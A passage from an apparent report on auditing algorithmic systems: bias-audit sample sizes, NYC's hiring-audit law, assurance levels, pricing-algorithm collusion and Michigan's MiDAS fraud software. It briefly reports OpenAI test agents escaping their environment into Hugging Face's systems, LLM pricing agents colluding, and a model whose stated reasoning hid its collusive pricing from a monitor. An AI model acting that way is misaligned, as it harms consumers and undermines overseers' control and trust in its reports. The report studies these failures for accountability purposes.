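In the earlier example of a benefits agency, reworking 100 random files was almost certain to reveal an error that affected 5% of cases. Showing that an agency makes more errors with one group than with another takes far more work.

Suppose the true error rates are 5% and 6%. A common design accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and aims for an 80% chance of finding one that does (80% power). The number of cases needed in each group is then approximately

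n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and 7.85 reflects the chosen chances of error. Here that comes to 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0001, or about 8,150.

| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 5% and 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,150 |
| 5% and 5.5% | 31,200 |

Halving the gap that an audit must detect roughly quadruples the work. At half an hour per file, reworking 8,150 cases in each of two groups would take 8,150 hours, or nearly five years for one person. If one of the groups has only 2,000 members, the auditor could check every file and still not know whether a difference was lasting or the result of one bad year.

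An audit that compares two groups of 300 and reports no significant difference shows very little about whether the groups differ by one or two percentage points. Readers can judge such a finding only if the report gives the sample size.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer has to publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool, but the law does not require an impact ratio of 0.80 or any other minimum.

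For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices to candidates at 391 employers. They found reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its hiring meets any of these conditions, and two employers with identical software can decide differently. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether an employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance" because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to.

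Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the researchers' explanation that employers probably posted favourable audits and withheld the rest. Employers have a financial incentive to do this. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasts a year costs at most $547,500. A published audit that shows bias could help someone bring a discrimination suit that costs much more.

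In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Most employers lease their tools from vendors, and their auditors typically have no direct access to the software or training data. The city could regulate employers within its boundaries, but not vendors based elsewhere.

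In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

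The department relied on complaints to find violations. But when state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of them never reached the department. Staff had also neither used their own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

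### The EU's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An audit under Local Law 144 consists mainly of calculating a few ratios, while these audits check whether a platform complies with a long list of duties. For example, the platform must publish reports on how it moderates content, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks that its service creates.

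An auditor can easily confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment, but showing that the assessment was honest or that the risks fell is harder. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) compares audit requirements in US and European law and finds that they often leave the meaning of "audit" vague.

Independent researchers have found reasons to check what platforms report. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Trujillo and colleagues of the Act's transparency database, which holds platforms' reports of their moderation decisions. The study found inconsistencies between platforms but did not establish that any were deliberate. Restrictions on data access at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta make it harder for outsiders to investigate further.

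### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report often can't tell whether a clean result came from three weeks of queries or three years inside the company, though the first should give them less confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference explicit.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can't detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
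| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to the model, some documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; samples of logs, some model internals, staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
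| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; every model, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

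In January 2026 only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready at different points in 2027. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI systems and so have a professional interest in more auditing.

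The scheme's best feature is its column listing what each level can't detect. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. A bank that bought an agent with an AAL-1 report would know that the developer had no glaring problems in the areas the auditor checked during the weeks of the audit, but not whether the developer had told the truth.

### What extra access buys

The levels are based on the assumption that deeper access makes an audit more reliable. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used simulated audits to test that assumption in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internal workings a probe could access, how many queries it could make, and the probe's size, which stood in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

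In one task, a probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, for each of 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes). With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can see from outside.

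Access mattered more when the developer cheated. In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes with access only to yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.50, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and access to its internal layers added about another 0.11, which brought the average across all budgets for queries and probe size to only about 0.69.

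The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. On average, a probe given only text and word probabilities scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts. One also given a single internal layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Deeper layers added very little. However, when the probes with full access and the most data were tested on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and some did no better than guessing on one kind.

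The simulations made the auditor's job easier in some ways. Each probe learned from many labelled examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, which a real auditor seldom has. The classifiers had only five inputs, and the models in the lie-detection training had lied because they were told to.

The results still suggest that a lender that refuses to reveal its model could instead let a bias auditor make 100,000 queries, which would probably be more useful. The auditor would then need some assurance that the answers came from the system that customers use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road, and lending software could likewise behave differently during an audit. Access to the model's internals would help the auditor check for this, but the auditor could also ask a few hundred customers for their decision letters, run the same applications again and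 compare the results.

### What changes between visits

If an auditor visits once a year and a fault starts on a random day, the next visit is six months away on average and twelve at most. If the auditor then takes two months to do the work and write it up, the detection delay D averages eight months and can reach 14, as it did at the benefits agency.

Some faults start and end between audits. If an auditor tests the system on one day a year, a fault that lasts 30 days has an 8% chance of being present that day. The auditor could still find it in the logs if the firm has kept them long enough.

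Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions changes. Under that rule, an audit of a lender's model might expire when the lender installed a new version or started lending in another country.

They also suggest that how often something is checked should depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters, such as management and safety culture, in depth. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour and settings.

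Vadlamani and colleagues go further and treat auditing as a continuous statistical problem. Someone sets a limit, such as an error rate of no more than 2%, and the auditor keeps estimating the risk that the system is breaking it. The sceptic who bet against the benefits software in the earlier e-process example was doing much the same. The paper argues for a research programme and does not test a working audit. It acknowledges that nobody has defined "safe" as precisely as some laws define bias, and that a firm may have to correct a live system without time to retrain it.

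More frequent audits don't help much if the firm knows exactly what to prepare for. Burnat and Davidson argue that announced audits encourage selective reporting, and that unannounced dates and minimum sample sizes make it harder.

### Auditors inside the firm

An embedded auditor works inside the firm for months or years. This can shorten D considerably, because the auditor can examine a change as it happens and question the staff who made it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on embedded evaluation. Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger number of outside auditors who are more independent but have less access.

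The investigation of a serious incident in July 2026 shows how limited an outside investigator's access can be. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

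The incident did not trigger mandatory reporting either. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

Legislators have since shown more interest in audits. California's SB 1119, approved on 10 September 2026, concerns children's safety with companion chatbots, and Goyal and colleagues count it among recent laws that require audits or related assessments. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would create audit requirements for frontier AI companies. Neither is aimed at lenders, benefits agencies or shops that use purchasing agents.

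Two embedded auditors at an assumed $200,000 each would cost $400,000 a year, even in years when they found nothing. The benefits agency underpaid its claimants by $60,000 a month. If an embedded auditor had reported the fault in month one instead of month 14, and the agency had corrected it 13 months sooner, claimants would have lost $780,000 less. In money alone, the auditors would save claimants about as much as they cost if the agency had such a fault once every two years, and the tenancies they might save would strengthen the case. But reworking 100 random files a month would catch the same fault with about 50 hours of work, so an agency should probably start with that.

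A long engagement can also make an auditor less independent, which is harder to notice. An auditor who works with the same engineers for three years may start to share their assumptions, and may hesitate to write a report that would end the contract. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit, and that an oversight body have the power to inspect it.

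### The charge that audits certify paperwork

An employer could comply with Local Law 144 by publishing a table of ratios, however bad the ratios were, and the city's reviewers missed most of the problems that state auditors later found in the same documents. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Brundage and colleagues say the danger that auditing becomes a "checkbox exercise" is among the most urgent problems facing their own proposal.

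*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the opposite problem, that auditors focus too much on a model's outputs and so fail to understand the organization around it. For example, a lender's model might score well even though nobody at the lender has the authority to switch it off, and an auditor would learn this only from interviews and documents.

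They propose examining both. They built a prototype with interview questions, a scoring grid for good practice and a template for the final report. They then tried it on a large private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found issues specific to each system, which is encouraging, though they ran the trials themselves. They assume that good procedures lead to good decisions but do not claim to have shown it. Showing it would take long studies across many organizations.

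The Comptroller's review is the best argument for audits in the New York case, since it was itself an audit and it exposed the weak enforcement. The state's auditors had no financial stake in a clean result, and they tested the city's complaints process by phoning it rather than only asking whether it existed.

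## Auditing pricing algorithms for collusion

An auditor could read all of a seller's pricing code and find only an instruction to maximize profit. Customers might still be paying too much, because the price also depends on how rival sellers' software reacts. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers hold prices above the competitive level without an agreement. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) explains that US courts don't treat tacit collusion alone as illegal, partly because it is hard to distinguish from independent decisions by firms that watch each other's prices.

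### How two programs can settle on a high price

Suppose two wholesalers, Ash and Elm, sell oat milk that costs them $8 a case. Each morning their pricing programs choose a price of $10 or $12. If both charge $10, each sells 100 cases, and if both charge $12, each sells 80. If the prices differ, the cheaper wholesaler sells 180 cases and the other sells 20. The table shows their daily profits, with Ash's first.

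| | Elm charges $10 | Elm charges $12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ash charges $10 | $200, $200 | $360, $80 |
| Ash charges $12 | $80, $360 | $320, $320 |

On any single day, Ash earns more by charging $10, whatever Elm does, and the same is true for Elm. Competition should therefore lead both to charge $10 and earn $200.

But the programs set prices every day and can react to the previous day's prices. Suppose each charges $12 if yesterday's prices were equal and $10 if they differed. If Ash cuts its price on Monday, it earns $360, which is $40 more than usual. On Tuesday both charge $10, and Ash earns $120 less than usual. On Wednesday both go back to $12, so the cut has cost Ash $80 overall.

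A program can arrive at such a rule by trial and error. In a simple method called Q-learning, it keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price, given yesterday's prices. After each day it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight later profits get. With δ at 0.95, staying at $12 is worth 320 ÷ 0.05 = $6,400. Cutting the price for a day is worth 360 + 0.95 × 200 + 0.95² × 6,400, or about $6,326. Once the estimates are close to these values, the program will keep charging $12.

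Ash's program contains no reference to an agreement. An auditor would see that the program lowers Ash's price after Elm lowers its own, but a competitive seller would do that too.

### The founding simulation and its critics

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market. The programs chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous period and began by choosing at random. The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

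profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain measures sellers' profit on a scale where 0% is the profit under full competition and 100% is the profit a monopoly would earn. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across the settings Calvano and colleagues tried. It was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices could mean that pricing programs had learned badly, not that they were colluding. Earlier researchers had found high prices even among programs with no memory, which cannot respond to a rival's price cut. To test for retaliation, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other program cut its own price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut reduced the profits of the program that made it.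 When the researchers removed the programs' memory, profits were only slightly above the competitive level. This is good evidence that the threat of retaliation was keeping prices high.

It is less clear how well the result carries over to real markets. At a middle setting, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. With a new price every five minutes, that would take about eight years. Prices begin to rise much sooner, and a firm could train its program before using it. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

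Other researchers dispute that the programs were colluding. According to Hartline and colleagues, den Boer and co-authors examined the same algorithm in 2022 and found insufficient evidence that it systematically learns collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin showed in 2023 that seemingly collusive prices can result from programs exploring too little. Brown and MacKay add in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) that simple algorithms that react to rivals can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. These objections would matter a great deal in court, but customers pay the higher price whether or not the programs are colluding.

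### German petrol stations

German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. The reports gave economists an unusually complete record of prices but didn't show which stations used pricing software.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from changes in how they set prices, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in an article with the same title. For each station, the team measured how often prices changed, how quickly the station responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and local weather. They found the week in which each measure changed most sharply, and counted the station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came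 in the summer of 2017, when suppliers' promotional material suggests the software became widely available.

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't, for instance by having better managers. To allow for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted the software, compared with markets where none did.

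In a January 2021 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied markets with two gas stations. Margins were about 38% higher where both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing software than where neither had, but no different where only one had. Stations without a local competitor saw no significant change after adopting it. If the software raised margins only by predicting demand better, those stations should have gained too.

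The higher margins took about a year to appear after both stations adopted the pricing programs, which fits with the programs learning slowly. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier working paper by Assad put the increase in margins at 28% where both stations adopted the software, and the 2021 draft used three measures of pricing behaviour and classed about 30% of stations as adopters. Every version found that margins rose where both stations adopted. But nobody observed the software directly, so the study can't show whether neighbouring stations used the same product. The researchers also said they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand.

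Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software, which would have made this study much easier. The team was not presenting its results until about 2020, some three years after the software spread. The prices arrived in real time, so most of that delay had other causes.

The feed may even have made collusion easier. Germany published prices to help drivers find cheap petrol, but Clark and Ershov point out that the feed also lets software monitor rivals perfectly. A station that cuts its price has little time to win customers before its neighbour responds. *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that monitors should examine a market's rules as well as the agents in it, and the German feed illustrates why.

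### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that language models could avoid both problems, since a firm can give them instructions in ordinary language and use them in many kinds of market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer therefore ran pricing experiments with language models as sellers. The models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

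Newer models can also collude. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in simulated markets with two or three sellers. They also checked whether a monitor could rely on the reasoning a model writes before setting a price. The most collusive model accurately reported that it intended to cooperate, but its stated reasoning did not match how it set prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its pricing also kept prices above the competitive level, so a monitor that checked only whether explanations were faithful would have passed it.

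Sellers can also collude without charging the same price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided a market with several products without communicating, each firm specializing in some of the products. A regulator looking for matching prices could easily miss this.

All of these results come from simulations, and most such studies use identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that real firms use different models, instructions and information, and asks whether collusion survives those differences. Profits fell when Calvano and colleagues matched their programs with new partners, which suggests that coordination can depend heavily on a particular partner.

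### The regret audit, step by step

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that uses only one seller's records to check whether that seller could have earned more by charging a different price on the same days, with its rivals' prices unchanged. The extra profit the seller missed is called its regret.

Suppose Elm charges $12 every day, and Ash's program charges $12 with 95% probability and $10 with 5% probability. In a simplified audit, the auditor looks at 200 days.

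1. **Collect the log.** It lists each day's price, the probability with which the program chose it, and the sales. Ash charged $12 on 190 days and sold 80 cases each time. It charged $10 on ten days and sold 180.
2. **Calculate profits.** At a cost of $8 a case, Ash earned $320 on each $12 day and $360 on each $10 day.
3. **Estimate what each price would have earned if Ash had always charged it.** The auditor divides each day's profit by the probability of that day's price, adds up the results for each price and divides by 200. For $10, this gives 10 × 360 ÷ 0.05 ÷ 200 = $360 a day. For $12, it gives 190 × 320 ÷ 0.95 ÷ 200 = $320.
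4. **Calculate the regret.** On each of the 190 days at $12, Ash would have earned $40 more at $10. Averaged over all 200 days, that is $38 a day.
5. **Compare it with a limit.** If the limit is $10 a day, Ash fails.

Now suppose both wholesalers compete and normally charge $10, and Ash tries $12 on ten of the 200 days. It earns $120 less on each of those days. Its regret is therefore 10 × $120 ÷ 200 = $6 a day, and it passes.

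The audit separates the two cases because it leaves out retaliation. Charging $12 makes sense for Ash only if a price cut would lead Elm to retaliate later. When each day is judged on its own, charging $12 is a repeated mistake.

In step 4, the auditor takes each price that Ash charged separately and checks whether some other price would have been better on the days Ash charged it. Hartline and colleagues call the result calibrated regret. A follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), uses an example to show that requiring low calibrated regret rules out more algorithms that promote collusion.

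The auditor doesn't need Elm's records or either wholesaler's code, and Ash can pass the audit whatever Elm does. Sellers may raise prices at the same time for a good reason. Hotels in a business district, for example, can all charge more during the week, when demand is higher.

### Why sellers must vary their prices

If Ash had charged $12 on all 200 days, its log would have no data on sales at $10, and the auditor could not estimate the regret. The original audit therefore requires a program to give every price on its list some chance of being chosen and to record those chances, which an ordinary sales log wouldn't include.

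Experimenting with prices costs sellers money. A competitive Ash loses $120 each time it tries $12, and a real seller may have dozens of possible prices, many of them obviously bad. The 2025 paper relaxes the requirement to use every price, but sellers still have to record the probabilities, and removing that requirement is an open problem.

The audit also needs a lot of data. In the example, the estimate for $10 is based on only ten days, and a festival on two of them could change the result. Petrol stations that change prices many times a day could build a useful log fairly quickly, but a landlord who relets a flat once a year would take much longer.

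### What a pass does not prove

The auditor usually doesn't know a seller's true costs, so a seller may be able to pass the audit by overstating them. Suppose Ash clearly fails at its true cost of $8 a case but claims a cost of $8.50. At the claimed cost, it earns $280 a day when it charges $12 and only $270 when it charges $10. Its regret falls to 50 cents a day, all from days when it charged $10, and it passes the audit.

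The 2025 paper's experiments confirm that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect high prices. The audit would work better for products whose costs are easy to check, such as petrol, which has a published wholesale price.

A seller can also pass the audit by ignoring information. Suppose Ash has a forecast that identifies quiet days, when cutting the price would raise its profit. If its program never uses the forecast, the audit may compare prices only across all days and miss that lower prices on quiet days would have earned more. Hartline and colleagues accept both gaps because a regulator can't see what a seller knows or believes. They take a pass to mean that the prices are consistent with competition under some plausible set of costs and information.

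They suggest a stricter test for software that a platform supplies to many sellers. If each seller enters its costs, the software could log them, and a regulator could require prices that are competitive for those costs. Sellers could still lie about their costs, but the software would use the false figure to set their prices, so they might lose money.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies or courts obtain suspect programs and test them in a simulation of the industry. Clark and Ershov propose that regulators look for programs that respond to a rival's price cut in a way that keeps prices high. Such tests can check for retaliation directly, but the simulation may not match the market closely enough to trigger it.

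### RealPage: from first use to remedy

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters and governments alleged that competing landlords supplied confidential information and that the software used it to push up rents. The cases are mainly about shared data and don't depend on programs having learned to collude by themselves. Clark and Ershov compare the claims to "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which competitors coordinate through a third party.

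The renters' claims cover leases from 18 October 2018 to 21 November 2025, according to their law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026). The software was therefore in use by late 2018. More than 20 lawsuits followed in 2022 and 2023, about four years or more later.

A remedy came several years later, in May 2026, when a federal judge in North Carolina approved a settlement between RealPage and the US Department of Justice, as Dixon (2026) reports in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, RealPage must stop using confidential, non-public information that it gathers to help landlords set rents, but it doesn't have to admit wrongdoing.

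The renters' own case against dozens of corporate landlords ended in October 2026, when a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. Renters have until 29 January 2027 to claim a share of what remains after legal fees and other costs. Some will have waited more than eight years for a partial refund of rent they say was too high.

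North Carolina's own case was still active when the Justice Department's settlement won approval. Some landlords have settled separately with governments. Two agreed to pay the District of Columbia a total of $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 3 November 2026) quotes a legal expert as saying the renters' settlement is "not the final word necessarily" in litigation over algorithmic pricing.

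## Appeals and complaints as a way of finding errors

A tenant seldom learns that software set the rent, but a public agency that stops someone's benefits must normally send a letter explaining how to appeal. In principle, then, everyone affected can object. Agencies depend on these objections because many of their errors trigger no technical alarm. The software applies the rule officials gave it, every server works normally, and no database holds the correct decision for comparison. The agency learns of the error only if the person affected notices it, understands it and objects in time.

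### What 1,800 appeals leave out

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 20% of them wrong. Of the 20,000 people with a wrong decision, 5% (1,000) appeal. Of the other 80,000, 1% (800) appeal. The agency receives 1,800 appeals, or 1.8% of its decisions, and may conclude that it gets nearly everything right.

If the tribunal judges every case correctly, it overturns 1,000 of the 1,800 decisions, or 56%. This overturn rate is far above the true error rate of 20%, because people with a wrong decision are more likely to appeal. The appeal rate greatly underestimates the error rate.

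Neither figure reliably shows change, because both also depend on how willing people are to appeal. In each row below, 1% of people who received a correct decision appeal it.

| Decisions that are wrong | Wrongly decided people who appeal | Appeals | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1,800 | 56% |
| 5% | 5% | 1,200 | 21% |
| 20% | 2% | 1,200 | 33% |

An agency that receives 1,200 appeals could be making 5,000 mistakes or 20,000. If appeals fall from 1,800 to 1,200, the agency may have improved, or its decision letters may have started going to old addresses.

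### Re-checking 400 cases

A random re-check avoids this problem because it doesn't wait for anyone to object. If the agency picks 400 decisions at random and works out the right answer to each, it should find about 80 errors. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) = 0.039

or about four percentage points. The agency would learn that between 16% and 24% of its decisions were wrong, which is between 16,000 and 24,000 people. At half an hour per file, the check would take 200 hours. It would need about the same number of files if the agency made a million decisions, because the margin depends almost entirely on the size of the sample.

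A re-check can still miss an error if the reviewer applies the same faulty rule to the same incomplete file. The reviewer may have to phone the person or a former employer, which takes longer than half an hour. The sample also identifies only about 80 of the 20,000 people with a wrong decision, so the agency would have to look for the rest.

### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to accuse tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud. The agency later re-examined the cases that nobody had appealed, so Michigan has unusually good figures for errors that appeals missed.

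The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* sets out how MiDAS worked:

1. The software looked for discrepancies between what employers and claimants had reported.
2. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic letters had 10 days to reply, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no reply came, it recorded that the claimant had deliberately lied. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant denied any intent.
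4. It demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state seized tax refunds and then took money from wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way of determining it. According to the plaintiffs in *Zynda et al v. Zimmer et al*, the questionnaire asked people whether they had given false information on purpose and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits, but didn't tell them what the agency thought they had misreported.

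Many people never saw the questions. A legal briefing by Gerdes (2016), *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, explains that the agency usually posted fraud notices to online accounts long after claimants had stopped receiving benefits and no longer had a reason to log in. Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits until June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her account in May 2014, and a year later MiDAS found her guilty of fraud because she hadn't replied. She owed $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails.

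This rule was especially bad for an agency that relied on appeals to find errors. A person who missed the questionnaire was likely to miss the notice of the decision too, and so would not know to appeal. The *Zynda* plaintiffs added that anyone accused of fraud lost access to the agency's programme for helping claimants with their cases.

### What the full review found

In August 2017, the agency announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* that it had reworked 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

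| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That comes to about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. Only 4,955 other cases from the period had gone through appeals, about 7% of all the fraud findings. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, about nine errors would have gone uncorrected for each one corrected on appeal.

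News reports often give a higher error rate. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) put it at 93%, based on an early review of only some of the cases. By May 2017, the agency had reversed 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*. The three figures cover different groups of cases.

Most of the people whose MiDAS fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat. A monitor that checked only the system's arithmetic would have found few errors, even though the penalty for fraud was up to four times the overpayment.

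The 44% figure suggests that adding a person may not be enough to fix such a system. Staff could make fraud findings, but they used the same decision rules as the software. Investigators may have received a different mix of cases, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure exactly how much they helped.

### The warnings in Michigan

CSG, the consulting firm that managed the project for the agency, suggested that MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review instead of making them automatically. It also suggested warning people that failing to reply would count against them. The agency did neither. But CSG had also urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

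Responsibility was also divided. The agency wrote the rules, a company called FAST Enterprises coded them, and CSG kept the project on schedule. FAST could truthfully say that its software did what the agency had asked.

A state audit in February 2016 found that judges who heard appeals upheld the unemployment agency in only 8% of misrepresentation cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). The judges reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%, so not all of those people won outright. The queue for hearings reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, and a ruling could therefore arrive long after the decision it concerned.

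Lawyers for the unemployed noticed the pattern too. Steve Gray, who directed a legal-aid project, told Michigan Public (2015) that fraud cases had jumped around the time the state began using MiDAS. One accused man had hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for his taxes, and a judge found no evidence against him. Gray was better placed to notice the pattern than any of his clients because he saw many accusations and each of them knew only about their own.

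The Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, filed the *Zynda* case in April 2015. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015) reported the center's complaint that MiDAS fined people without any human oversight. Gray and a colleague sent a memorandum to the US Department of Labor on 19 May. Michigan's unemployment agency switched off automatic fraud decisions that August.

Individual objections had much less effect. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time. The hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015. The agency cleared him on 30 September 2015, three weeks after he sued, and returned the money.

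MiDAS's records could have settled arguments about who had made a decision. When the software changed the status of a case, it wrote "batch" beside the change. An agency witness said that an examiner had decided the fraud case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, but the court noticed the word "batch" beside changes made within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

### From the switch-off to compensation

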